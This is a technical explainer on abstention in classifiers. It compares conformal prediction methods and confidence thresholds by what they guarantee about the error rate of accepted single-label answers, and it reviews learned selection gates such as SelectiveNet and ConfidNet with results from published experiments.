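The table shows both versions applied to three inputs with four classes and $q = 0.90$. It also shows the exclusive version when the top label is always kept, and the probability that randomized APS returns a single label.

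| Softmax outputs | Running total | Inclusive: labels | Exclusive: labels | Exclusive, top label always kept | With random number: chance of one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 93% |
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.85, 0.95, 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The inclusive version answers only the first input, which is what an MSP threshold of 0.90 should do. The exclusive version abstains on that input and answers the second, where the top two classes are almost tied. If the softmax outputs are correct, the answer it withholds has a 3% chance of being wrong, while the answer it gives has a 50% chance.

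Always keeping the top label removes the empty sets but doesn't fix the ranking. A set then has one label whenever $\sigma_{(1)} + \sigma_{(2)} > q$, so the rule thresholds the *sum* of the top two outputs. That sum is 0.98 for both the first and the second input, so the rule can't accept the confident answer and refuse the near tie at any value of $q$.

The random version falls in between. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, write APS in terms of the probability of keeping the last label, from which the chance of a singleton follows:

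$$\Pr[\text{one label}] = \begin{cases} q / \sigma_{(1)} & \text{if } \sigma_{(1)} \ge q \\[2pt] \dfrac{\sigma_{(1)} + \sigma_{(2)} - q}{\sigma_{(2)}} & \text{if } \sigma_{(1)} < q \le \sigma_{(1)} + \sigma_{(2)} \\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.90$, an input with an MSP of exactly 0.90 always gets one label, but an input with an MSP of 1 gets an empty set one time in ten. Above $q$, a higher MSP therefore makes an answer slightly less likely. The same input can also get an answer on one run and an abstention on the next, which would be hard to explain to a user.

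### Which version does the software use?

Both versions are in use under the name APS. In Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial, the APS formula is inclusive to avoid empty sets, but the accompanying Python code is exclusive. A reader who implements the formula and one who copies the code could therefore build nearly opposite abstention rules.

MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction, keeps the last label by default, but users can set it to drop the label or decide at random. Only the random setting can produce empty sets. In TorchUncertainty's source code, APS uses the random number by default, and switching it off gives the exclusive version, which doesn't guarantee that the set includes the top label. The code then divides each set by its number of labels, so an empty set causes a division by zero. Anyone building an abstention rule on a library can run a very confident input through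 the library, such as the first one in the table, and check that the set contains one label.

### Each version needs its own threshold

The table uses $q = 0.90$ for every version only to make them easy to compare. In practice, $q$ comes from calibration, and the versions need different values to reach the same set coverage.

The exclusive version should be calibrated with the total softmax output up to and including the true label. The inclusive version keeps a label when the total for the labels ranked above it is less than $q$, so its calibration score leaves out the true label's own softmax output. That score is zero whenever the network's top-ranked label is correct. It is never larger than the exclusive score, so calibration never gives the inclusive version a higher $q$.

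The difference can be enormous. Suppose a two-class network is right on 95% of inputs and the target set coverage is 90%. The exclusive score is the MSP for right answers and exactly 1 for wrong ones. Its 90th percentile is therefore higher than the MSP of almost 95% of the right answers. There are then three possible outcomes:

- Exclusive sets with this $q$ have one label for about 95% of inputs and are empty for the most confident 5%.
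- Inclusive sets with the same $q$ have one label for only about the most confident 5% of inputs, and two labels for the rest.
- Inclusive sets with their own score have one label every time. The score is zero for 95% of calibration examples, so the calibrated threshold is also zero and the system never abstains.

All three meet the 90% target. Angelopoulos and Bates's formula uses the second combination, calibrating inclusive sets with the exclusive score. Each set then has one more label than it needs, which probably explains why Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova found that APS without the random number gave trivial two-label sets on their two-class tasks.

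If a network is more accurate than the target set coverage, its top label alone meets the target, so there is no need to abstain. To reach exactly 90% set coverage on such a network, a method must leave out some right answers, which makes some sets empty.

### Singletons from LAC

A LAC set has one label when the top class is above the cutoff $t$ and the runner-up is below it:

$$\sigma_{(1)} \ge t > \sigma_{(2)}.$$

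If $t$ is above 0.5, two classes can't both reach it, so the rule is an MSP threshold at $t$. At a lower cutoff, whether LAC answers usually depends on the runner-up's probability. At $t = 0.2$, the three inputs in the table get one, two and two labels, so LAC answers the confident input and refuses the near tie. Exclusive APS can return an empty set when the MSP is too high, but LAC can't.

With two classes, the runner-up's probability is $1 - \sigma_{(1)}$, so LAC always reduces to an MSP threshold. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova give this threshold as $\max(q, 1-q)$, which is lowest when $q = 0.5$. Every set then contains only the top label, so set coverage equals accuracy and the system never abstains.

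A stricter coverage target can therefore lead to *fewer* abstentions. For a 95% accurate two-class network, a target of 90% produces some empty sets, a target of 95% produces almost no abstentions, and a target of 99% produces two-label sets. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova lowered $\alpha$, abstentions first fell as the empty sets disappeared, then rose as two-label sets replaced singletons. Someone who wants to abstain on 10% of inputs can't do so by setting $\alpha$ to 0.1.

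### Designing sets for singletons

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) derives the score that gives the fewest sets with more than one label at a fixed set coverage. Each set contains only the top label if its softmax output is at least a calibrated value $c$, and all the labels otherwise. The goal of producing singletons therefore also leads to an MSP threshold.

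Sets of all 1,000 ImageNet classes are useless as shortlists, so Wang and colleagues also propose SOCOP, a compromise that penalises both non-singleton sets and average set size. The table shows results for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with a target of 95%.

| Method | Average labels per set | Sets with more than one label |
|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 3.16 | 60.3% |
| LAC | 2.27 | 46.6% |
| SOCOP | 2.48 | 37.0% |
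| Top label or all labels | 249.5 | 24.9% |

Empty sets were very rare here, so a singleton rule would answer about 75% of images with the last method and 40% with RAPS. The higher rate doesn't show that the last method is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its multi-label sets contain every label and can't miss the true one, so every miss that the 95% target allows falls on an image the rule answers. With the other methods, some misses fall on sets with several labels, where the rule abstains anyway.

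Some users can accept more than one label. Wang and colleagues give the example of two employees who can each check one candidate, so that a set of two is still useful. The rule then becomes to answer when the set has at most $k$ labels. For inclusive APS sets, this means

$$\sigma_{(1)} + \dots + \sigma_{(k)} \ge q,$$

a threshold on the total probability of the top $k$ classes. With $k = 2$ and $q = 0.90$, the system would accept both the confident input and the near tie from the earlier table. That is sensible if it returns both labels of the near tie, since together they have a probability of 0.98. If it returns only the top label, it is again giving an answer that is wrong about half the time.

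## What does the conformal guarantee say about accepted answers?

The conformal guarantee applies to all inputs together, not separately to the inputs that a singleton rule answers, which are those whose prediction set contains exactly one label. With a 90% coverage target, the error rate among the answered inputs can be well below 10%, slightly above it, or 100%.

### Where the misses fall

A set that lacks the true label (a miss) is either empty, a singleton or larger. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_{2+}$ be the shares of inputs that get sets of each kind. Empty sets always miss. If $r_1$ is the error rate among singletons and $r_{2+}$ the miss rate among larger sets, the overall miss rate is

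$$M = p_0 + r_1 p_1 + r_{2+}\, p_{2+}.$$

The conformal guarantee keeps $M$ at or below $\alpha$. Dropping the last term, which can't be negative, gives a limit on the singleton error:

$$r_1 \le \frac{M - p_0}{p_1} \le \frac{\alpha}{p_1}.$$

If the target coverage is 90% and 60% of prediction sets are singletons, up to 10/60 of the accepted answers, or 16.7%, can be wrong. This limit reaches 100% when 10% or fewer of the sets are singletons.

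*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2023) describes two outcomes for a two-class problem, both with 90% set coverage. In the first, 80% of inputs get a correct singleton, 10% a wrong singleton and 10% a set with both labels. A rule that answers only when the set is a singleton answers 90% of inputs, and 11% of its answers are wrong. In the second, 90% of inputs get both labels and 10% get a wrong singleton, so every answer is wrong. The conformal guarantee allows this second outcome, although no sensible network would produce it.

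Since $M$ is a weighted average, singletons can have a miss rate below $M$ only if the other sets have one above it. With two classes and no empty sets, the other sets contain both labels and never miss. All the misses are then singletons, so the singleton error rate is above $M$ whenever there are any two-label sets and any misses. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point for any number of classes. Sets that contain every label can't miss, so leaving them out raises the miss rate among the rest.

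What the miss rate measures also depends on what the system returns when it abstains. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, point out that if the system returns an empty set, the miss rate counts both errors and abstentions. A system that answers 2% of inputs wrongly and abstains on 20% would have a miss rate of 22% and fail a 90% target, although only 2.5% of its answers are wrong. If the system instead returns every label when it abstains, the miss rate is the share of *all* inputs that get a wrong answer. Limiting this share, as Basu does, is a legitimate form of selective classification, but it must still be divided by coverage to give the error rate among the answers.

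### Skin lesions and tumour slides

Mehrtens and colleagues tested APS on two sets of medical images. HAM10K contains photographs of seven skin conditions. CAMELYON17 contains microscope slides of tissue from five clinics. The researchers cut these slides into small patches and classified each patch by whether it showed a tumour.

| | HAM10K | CAMELYON17 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 7 | 2 |
| Network accuracy | 77.8% | 97.6% |
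| Calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |

The results are averages over five ResNet-34 networks trained on each dataset, with ten random calibration sets for each network. On test images from the same source as the training images, overall set coverage was close to the target for both datasets, but on HAM10K coverage varied considerably with set size. Singletons there contained the true label more often than the target, so the remaining sets must have contained it less often.

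Mehrtens and colleagues argue that conformal prediction isn't what makes singletons accurate. Singletons tend to be accurate because they mark inputs on which the network is confident, and a plain confidence threshold would select such inputs too. The conformal step controls neither how accurate the singletons are nor how many there are. Mehrtens and colleagues conclude that practitioners shouldn't use conformal sets to select answers. The argument is especially strong for inclusive APS sets, where answering on singletons is the same as applying an MSP threshold.

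Raising the target may not help much either, because it can also reduce the share of singletons. This happened when Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, and most of the sets were uninformative. If raising the target from 90% to 95% cuts the share of singletons from 60% to 30%, the limit on their error rate stays at 16.7%.

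They recommend setting a confidence threshold with *Learn then Test* instead, which can need a lot of labelled data. On CAMELYON17 with 1,000 calibration images, refusing more than 40% of the patches hardly raised the guaranteed accuracy further, while 10,000 images made higher guarantees possible. That fits the exact binomial bound, which loosens as the threshold accepts fewer calibration images.

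### Estimating the error from unlabelled inputs

Mehrtens and colleagues go too far when they write that conformal prediction can't provide any guarantee for singletons. The limit $\alpha / p_1$ is a guarantee, though often a weak one. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues go further and derive the exact singleton error for two classes:

$$r_1 = \frac{\alpha - p_0}{p_1}.$$

The proof uses the equation for $M$. With two classes, a set larger than a singleton contains both labels, so $r_{2+} = 0$, and solving for $r_1$ gives the result if the miss rate is exactly $\alpha$. This is guaranteed if the data are exchangeable, the method breaks ties between scores at random, and it runs online, meaning that the true label of each input arrives before the next prediction and joins the calibration data.

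The formula is useful because a system can count empty sets and singletons without true labels. Suppose a two-class system with $\alpha = 0.05$ processes 1,000 inputs and returns 10 empty sets, 500 singletons and 490 two-label sets. About 50 sets should miss the true label, including the 10 empty ones. That leaves about 40 wrong answers among the 500 singletons, or 8%. For Mehrtens and colleagues' two outcomes, the same calculation gives error rates of 11% and 100%, so a user could identify the useless system from its set sizes alone.

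The estimate can be noisy, especially at high values of $\alpha$, where many sets are empty and few singletons remain. It can be negative if a batch contains more empty sets than expected misses. It also relies on the assumed miss rate being correct. If new inputs differ from the calibration data, the true miss rate can rise while the set sizes barely change, and the estimate wouldn't reflect the increase.

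Linusson and colleagues had already used nearly the same formula in 2016, for systems that calibrate once and then keep the threshold. In that setting the miss rate depends on the luck of the calibration draw. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues allow for this by building the sets at a stricter level,

$$\tilde\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. The true miss rate is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a user who wants a miss rate of at most 10% has to build the sets at 6.1%.

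If 80% of these sets are singletons and none are empty, the singleton error is at most $10/80 = 12.5\%$. The paper's formula puts the stricter 6.1% in the numerator, which would give 7.7%. But the high-confidence limit on the miss rate is 10%, so the argument supports only the 12.5% bound. The shares of singletons and empty sets also have sampling error, though unlabelled inputs are usually easy to collect in large enough numbers to make it small.

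### Error-reject curves

Changing $\alpha$ changes both the error rate among singletons and the share of inputs refused. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues plot one against the other as an error-reject curve, which has the same purpose as a risk-coverage curve. They tried three versions of conformal prediction on three two-class datasets.

The qsar-biodeg data set classifies 1,055 chemicals by whether they biodegrade readily. With a nearest-neighbour method and 100 initial training examples, at most about 40% of the prediction sets were singletons at any value of $\alpha$, so the system had to refuse at least about 60% of inputs. Refusals were common at both low and high values of $\alpha$, so some refusal rates had two different error rates. When two values of $\alpha$ give the same number of singletons, the lower one is better because it gives fewer errors.

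The spambase experiment, on a set of 4,601 emails, used 500 examples to train a random forest and another 500 to calibrate it. The model could reach very low error rates, but perhaps only at an unacceptably high refusal rate. The third experiment, on housing data, retrained the model in ten rounds as new labels arrived. All three experiments used small tabular datasets and no deep networks, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how large the trade-off between errors and refusals would be for an image classifier.

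The formula is exact only for two classes. With more classes, sets with more than one label can also exclude the true label, so $(\alpha - p_0)/p_1$ becomes an upper limit on the singleton error. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting such problems into several two-class ones, each separating one class from all the others.

A user can also apply the formula to groups that are known in advance, such as men and women, by calibrating each group separately and counting its empty sets and singletons. That doesn't work for the true classes, because nobody knows which unlabelled inputs belong to which class.

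### Making singletons more common

Since the limit is $\alpha / p_1$, one way to lower it is to produce more singletons at the same set coverage. SOCOP, the singleton-optimised method by Wang and colleagues, starts from the problem

$$\min_{\mathcal{C}} \; \Pr\big[|\mathcal{C}(x)| > 1\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[|\mathcal{C}(x)|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[y \in \mathcal{C}(x)] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

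At $\lambda = 0$, this is the method that returns either the top label or all labels. As $\lambda$ grows, the sets approach those of LAC. Wang and colleagues use a separate tuning set to choose a value in between, at the point where reducing the average set size further starts to eliminate many singletons.

They tested the method on ImageNet, on TissueMNIST (microscope images of eight kinds of kidney cell) and on MMLU (four-option multiple-choice questions, answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The table gives the share of singletons at a 95% target and, in brackets, the upper limit on their error rate, which is 5% divided by that share. Empty sets were rare enough to ignore.

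| Method | ImageNet, ViT-H-14 | TissueMNIST | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 68.6% (7.3%) | 15.6% (32%) | 22.1% (23%) |
| LAC | 77.6% (6.4%) | 21.2% (24%) | 32.5% (15%) |
| SOCOP | 82.5% (6.1%) | 36.2% (14%) | 41.3% (12%) |
| Top label or all labels | 86.5% (5.8%) | 43.8% (11%) | 45.6% (11%) |

On an easy task with a strong network, the limit is close to 5% for every method. On the harder tasks, it could be badly wrong to read "95%" as the accuracy of the answers. On TissueMNIST, the limit is 24% with LAC and 14% with SOCOP, whose sets are only slightly larger on average (2.85 labels against 2.65).

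A lower limit doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors among the answers, though. All of the last method's misses are singletons, so the figures in its row are roughly its actual error rates, while the other methods' error rates can be below their limits. LAC's answers on MMLU could therefore be more accurate than the last method's, despite LAC's higher limit. SOCOP's guarantee, like that of any split conformal method, is still about set coverage over all inputs.

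### Tightening the level to allow for selection

A user can also work backwards from the limit. If 60% of sets will be singletons and at most 10% of the answers may be wrong, the sets need a miss rate of 6%. But stricter sets are larger, which changes the share of singletons.

InfoSP, a method by Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, finds a consistent pair of values for a batch of inputs. The user defines which sets are informative, for example those with at most one label. The method then does the following:

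1. For each of the $m$ new inputs, find the smallest level $\alpha$ at which its set would have at most one label.
2. Find the largest number $\ell$ such that at least $\ell$ inputs have a level of at most $\alpha^* \ell / m$, where $\alpha^*$ is the target error among the answers.
3. Select those inputs, and build their sets at the level $\alpha^* \ell / m$.

With 1,000 inputs, a 10% target and $\ell = 600$, the sets use a level of 6%, and dividing that by the 60% of inputs selected gives 10% again. This rule for choosing $\ell$ is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false positives when testing many hypotheses. All the inputs share one calibration set, so their levels aren't independent. This is the difficult part of the proof, but Gazin and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds.

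InfoSP limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of selected sets that omit the true label. It can be too conservative when few inputs qualify, so Gazin and colleagues propose a variant that first uses part of the calibration data to discard unpromising inputs. Both versions need the whole batch before selecting any inputs, so they can't be used in a system that has to respond to each input immediately.

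Solomon and colleagues developed a more powerful method with a version for inputs that arrive one at a time, OGInfoSP-Cal. Its general form weighs sets of different sizes against each other, but if only single labels count as informative, the rule simplifies to an MSP threshold:

$$\sigma_{(1)} > \frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\,(1 - \alpha^*).$$

Calibration picks the smallest $\mu \ge 0$ for which $(\text{errors} + 1)/(\text{answers} + 1) \le \alpha^*$. Gurram applied the same add-one rule to shop receipts. So even a method designed for conformal sets chooses a point on the MSP risk-coverage curve by counting errors among the accepted answers.

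A weakness of the formula is that the threshold can never exceed $1 - \alpha^*$, which is 0.9 for a 10% target. If a network is so overconfident that 12% of its answers scored above 0.9 are wrong, the method will usually refuse everything, even though a threshold of 0.99 might have met the target.

The guarantee for inputs that arrive one at a time is also weaker than it may seem, because the false coverage rate for a single input is the probability that the system answers *and* is wrong. A system that answers 20% of inputs and gets half of those wrong has a false coverage rate of only 10%. Solomon and colleagues also prove control of the error rate among answers in this setting, but only in the limit of large training and calibration sets and under further assumptions.

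### Selecting first and calibrating afterwards

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) reverses the order of calibration and acceptance. Its method, SCRC, first accepts the most confident inputs, using MSP or any other score, and then calibrates prediction sets on only the accepted calibration examples. The guarantee therefore covers accepted inputs directly, and there is no need to divide by the share of singletons.

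Choosing the acceptance threshold from the calibration data creates a subtle problem. The calibration examples help to set the bar that they have to clear, while a new input does not, so the accepted examples and an accepted new input are no longer exchangeable. Xu and colleagues offer two solutions:

- SCRC-T includes the new input when it computes the acceptance threshold, so that every input has the same role. The expected miss rate among accepted inputs is then at most $\alpha$, but the system has to recompute its thresholds for every new input.
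- SCRC-I computes both thresholds once and adds safety margins for sampling error. Its limit on the miss rate holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the calibration data.

They tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and on more than 35,000 retinal photographs, which clinicians had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. The table gives the results for SCRC-I with a 10% risk limit, a target coverage of 70% and $\delta = 0.05$. For the retinal images, risk is a weighted loss that depends on the order of the grades, not a simple miss rate.

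| Dataset | Risk among accepted inputs | Average labels per accepted set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.6% | 2.45 |
| Retina images | 9.4% | 2.57 |

SCRC-T performed almost identically. Both methods met the risk limit and gave accepted inputs much smaller sets than refused ones. Xu and colleagues also tried four confidence scores, including MSP and the probability margin. The choice of score affected the size of the sets but not whether the guarantee held.

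Still, accepted inputs got about two and a half labels on average, so SCRC doesn't provide the single answer that many users need. The CIFAR-10 figure is surprisingly high for a ten-class task. If the top label had been right for at least 90% of the accepted images, one label per set would have been enough, so the network was probably much less accurate than most CIFAR-10 classifiers. A more accurate network would produce smaller sets.

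If SCRC were forced to return only the top label, there would be no set size to adjust. The only way to lower the error rate would be to accept fewer inputs, which is ordinary selective classification. Xu and colleagues suggest trying several acceptance thresholds and keeping the one with the smallest sets, but their main theorem doesn't cover a threshold chosen that way.

### What to ask for when one label is needed

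The table compares what each method limits. "On average" means averaged over possible calibration sets.

| Method | What it limits | Among which inputs | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS, RAPS, LAC, SOCOP | Sets without the true label | All | On average |
| Two-class reject option, calibrated once | Wrong labels | Singletons | With chosen confidence, given the shares of empty sets and singletons |
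| InfoSP for single labels | Wrong labels | Selected inputs in a batch | On average |
| SCRC-T | Sets without the true label (or another loss) | Accepted | On average |
| SCRC-I | Sets without the true label (or another loss) | Accepted | With chosen confidence |
| Confidence threshold with an exact binomial bound | Wrong labels | Answered | With chosen confidence |

A user who needs one label should ask for an upper limit on selective risk, the confidence level at which it holds, and the coverage at that limit. A confidence threshold chosen by fixed-sequence testing provides all three for any number of classes, and the user can apply the threshold to each new input as it arrives.

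It can also certify much lower error rates from the same number of labels. With 1,000 calibration examples and the correction described above, the conformal reject option can't certify a miss rate below 3.9%. If a threshold accepts 800 of the same examples without an error, the exact binomial bound certifies a selective risk of about 0.4%. Much of this gap comes from the loose correction, and a tighter one would narrow it.

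Conformal sets are more useful for the inputs the system refuses, where they can give a specialist a shortlist. But the 90% coverage guarantee is for all inputs taken together, and the specialist sees only the refused ones. On HAM10K, singletons contained the true label more than 90% of the time, while the other sets contained it less than 90% of the time. Anyone who wants 90% coverage on these shortlists should fix the acceptance threshold first and then calibrate the sets on refused examples only.

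## How does a learned selection gate work, and does the gate itself help?

The MSP, margin and APS rules apply a fixed formula to a network's outputs, whereas a selection gate learns its own weights from examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed SelectiveNet for systems in which the share of inputs to answer is set in advance. They compare this setting to an exam with ten topics in which students answer any five questions. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who prepares all ten.

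### Three heads on one network

SelectiveNet attaches three output heads to one shared body, the part of the network that computes the features:

- The prediction head outputs the class, through softmax as usual.
- The selection head is the gate. It outputs one number $g$ between 0 and 1, and the system answers when $g$ is above 0.5 or above a threshold set after training.
- The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. The finished system doesn't use it.

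The prediction head and the gate share a selective loss. For a batch of $m$ training examples with losses $\ell_i$ and gate values $g_i$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_i g_i \ell_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat\phi)^2, \qquad \hat\phi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i,$$

where $c$ is the target coverage and $\lambda = 32$. The fraction is a soft version of selective risk, in which an example counts in proportion to its gate value. The other term is a penalty for coverage below the target. Coverage above the target costs nothing directly.

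The auxiliary head has an ordinary loss that weights every example equally, and the total loss is the average of the selective and auxiliary losses. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that without the auxiliary head, the network would concentrate on part of the training set before its body had learned useful basic features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong examples.

### One batch

Take a batch of four examples and a target coverage of 0.8.

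| Loss | Gate value | Weight in the selective risk | Effect on the selective risk of raising the gate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 41% | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 36% | −0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 18% | +0.28 |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 5% | +0.73 |

The gate values add up to 2.2, so coverage is $2.2/4 = 0.55$. The weighted losses add up to $0.09 + 0.16 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.85$, so the selective risk is $0.85/2.2 = 0.386$. The plain average of the losses is 0.825. Coverage is 0.25 short of the target, so the penalty is $32 \times 0.25^2 = 2.0$ and the selective loss is 2.386.

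The penalty keeps the gate open. Without it, training could lower the selective risk to 0.1 by closing the gate on every example except the easiest.

The last column is the rate of change of the selective risk $\hat R$ with respect to each gate value, $(\ell_i - \hat R)/\sum_j g_j$. Reducing $\hat R$ means raising the gate values of examples with a loss below $\hat R$ and lowering those of examples with a higher loss. In this batch the coverage penalty has a much stronger effect. It falls at a rate of 4 as any one gate value rises, so the next training step would raise all four. The gate values of the hard examples start to fall only when coverage is within a few points of the target.

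The weights in the third column also apply to the prediction head, which gets 41% of its training signal from the easiest example and 5% from the hardest. The gate therefore affects how the classifier is trained as well as which of its answers are accepted.

(The coverage in the loss isn't quite the share of inputs answered. In this batch, two of the four gate values are above 0.5, so the system would answer 50%. If all four were 0.8, the loss would count the target of 0.8 as met, but the system would answer everything.)

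### The 2019 results

Geifman and El-Yaniv compared SelectiveNet with MSP on an ordinary network, using VGG-16 for both. They trained a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage level. The table gives selective risk on CIFAR-10.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |

SelectiveNet was better at every coverage, but the test set has only 10,000 images, and at 80% coverage it made about 69 errors against 84. On photographs of cats and dogs, the gap at 80% coverage was larger, with error rates of 0.35% and 0.68%. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, the two methods tied at 95% coverage, and SelectiveNet was slightly better at lower coverages.

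Without held-out data, SelectiveNet also came closer to its target coverage than an MSP threshold set on the training images. It missed by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 12 for the MSP threshold. The MSP threshold was always too strict, presumably because the network gave higher scores to images it had trained on. With a target of 75%, the network answered only 64% of test images. SelectiveNet's advantage disappears once the user sets each threshold at a percentile of held-out scores, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did for the error rates above.

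A network trained for one coverage can be used at another, but it can perform worse. The next table shows the selective risk of three of the networks on CIFAR-10, with each network's threshold adjusted to reach three coverages.

| Trained for | Used at 70% | Used at 80% | Used at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| 80% | 0.34% | 0.86% | 2.40% |
| 90% | 0.51% | 0.79% | 2.43% |

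A network trained for a given coverage is close to the best choice at that coverage, as Geifman and El-Yaniv conclude, but the benefit of matching the two is small and irregular. The network trained for 90% coverage had the lowest error at 80%. At 70%, its error was higher than MSP's 0.42%, though it varied a lot between the three training runs. Someone who expects to change coverage often would need several networks, whereas a single MSP network works at every coverage.

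None of these results separates the gate's effect from the classifier's. An experiment could do so either by adding a gate to a fixed, ordinary classifier or by keeping SelectiveNet's classifier and replacing its gate.

### A gate on a frozen network

A post-hoc gate leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. The user runs labelled examples through the trained classifier, records the features and whether each answer was right, and trains a small network to predict from the features whether the answer is right. Ideally the examples are held out from the classifier's training data, because the classifier makes few errors on that data and those errors are unrepresentative.

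If this small network minimises cross-entropy on the right-or-wrong labels, then with unlimited data and enough flexibility it converges to

$$g^*(h) = \Pr[f(x) = y \mid h],$$

where $h$ is the input's feature vector. This is the ranking that Chow's rule calls for, and the best possible one for any fixed classifier. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* offers two ways to learn it: predict the classifier's loss on each input, or minimise a smooth approximation of AURC. With unlimited data, both recover the correct order.

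So a gate on a frozen network estimates the same quantity as MSP, and can outperform it only by being more accurate. That requires information that the largest softmax output loses. Suppose a network gives an MSP of 0.9 to many photographs, half taken by day and half at night, and is right on 98% of the daytime ones but 70% of the night ones. MSP ranks them all equally, whereas a gate that can tell from the features which were taken at night would rank the daytime ones first. A gate with MSP as its sole input could only rescale it, which wouldn't help unless a higher MSP sometimes meant a lower chance of being right.

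*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) recounts the claim by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that abstaining by confidence is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. For example, a straight line might separate two classes cleanly at one end and badly at the other. Points at equal distances from the line get equal confidence, so no confidence threshold can reject only the bad end, but a separate rejection function could. This doesn't contradict the result that, for a fixed classifier, a threshold on the *true* probability of being right is optimal, because the classifier's own score may be a poor guide to that probability.

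### ConfidNet

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained a well-known head of this kind, ConfidNet. It has five layers and reads the features from the frozen classifier's second-to-last layer. It learns to predict the softmax output of the true class, $\sigma_y$, which is known during training, rather than a right-or-wrong label. If $\sigma_y$ is above 0.5, the answer must be right, because no other class can score higher. If it is below $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong, because the top class always gets at least $1/C$. Between those values the answer can be right or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found little overlap in practice.

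ConfidNet learns to predict $\sigma_y$ by minimising squared error. On CIFAR-10, a head trained this way detected errors better than the same head trained on right-or-wrong labels. Corbière and colleagues suggest that $\sigma_y$ gives the head more information about each example, which matters when there are few errors to learn from.

In theory, though, the target $\sigma_y$ has a drawback. The best prediction of it from the input is its average over the labels the input could have, $\sum_k \eta_k \sigma_k$, which isn't the probability of being right. If the softmax outputs are exact, this average equals the sum of their squares, which is DOCTOR's score, so a perfectly trained ConfidNet would sometimes rank a riskier answer above a safer one, as DOCTOR does. The problem largely disappears when the network is very overconfident, because $\sigma_k$ is then close to 1 for the predicted class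 and close to 0 for the rest.

After training the head, Corbière and colleagues copied the network's body and adjusted the copy to predict confidence better. The original classifier still supplies the answers, so accuracy doesn't change, but the system has to run two bodies.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a longer follow-up, gives averages over five runs. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for detecting errors, which is high when the lowest confidence scores belong mostly to wrong answers.

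| Dataset and network | MSP | ConfidNet, trained on the classifier's training set | ConfidNet, trained on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.3% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.1% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| SVHN, small convolutional | 46.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

With the standard training procedure, ConfidNet beat MSP in every row. It reduced AURC more modestly, from 1.27% to 1.18% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.3% to 10.8% on CIFAR-100, where Monte Carlo dropout did better at 10.1%.

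Part of the gain came from the copied body. On CIFAR-100, the head alone had an AUPR of 71.3%, the same as MSP, and adjusting the copied body raised it to 73.6%. In the 2019 paper, the head alone scored 72.7%, slightly above MSP's 72.0%. So for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the classifier's existing features seem to contain little usable information beyond MSP, or at least little that this head could extract. On MNIST, however, the head alone produced nearly all of the improvement with the convolutional network.

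### Too few errors to learn from

ConfidNet did worse than MSP on three of the five tasks when trained on held-out data (last column of the table). This is surprising, because held-out data should be better for training a gate.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* attributes this result to too few errors in the held-out set. That set was 10% of the data, or about 6,000 images for MNIST, and a network with over 97% accuracy gets fewer than 180 of them wrong. On CIFAR-100, however, the network was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones, so it made about 1,700 errors on 5,000 held-out images, compared with roughly 2,000 on the whole training set. The head could learn from a similar number of errors, and the held-out ones were more like those it would meet later.

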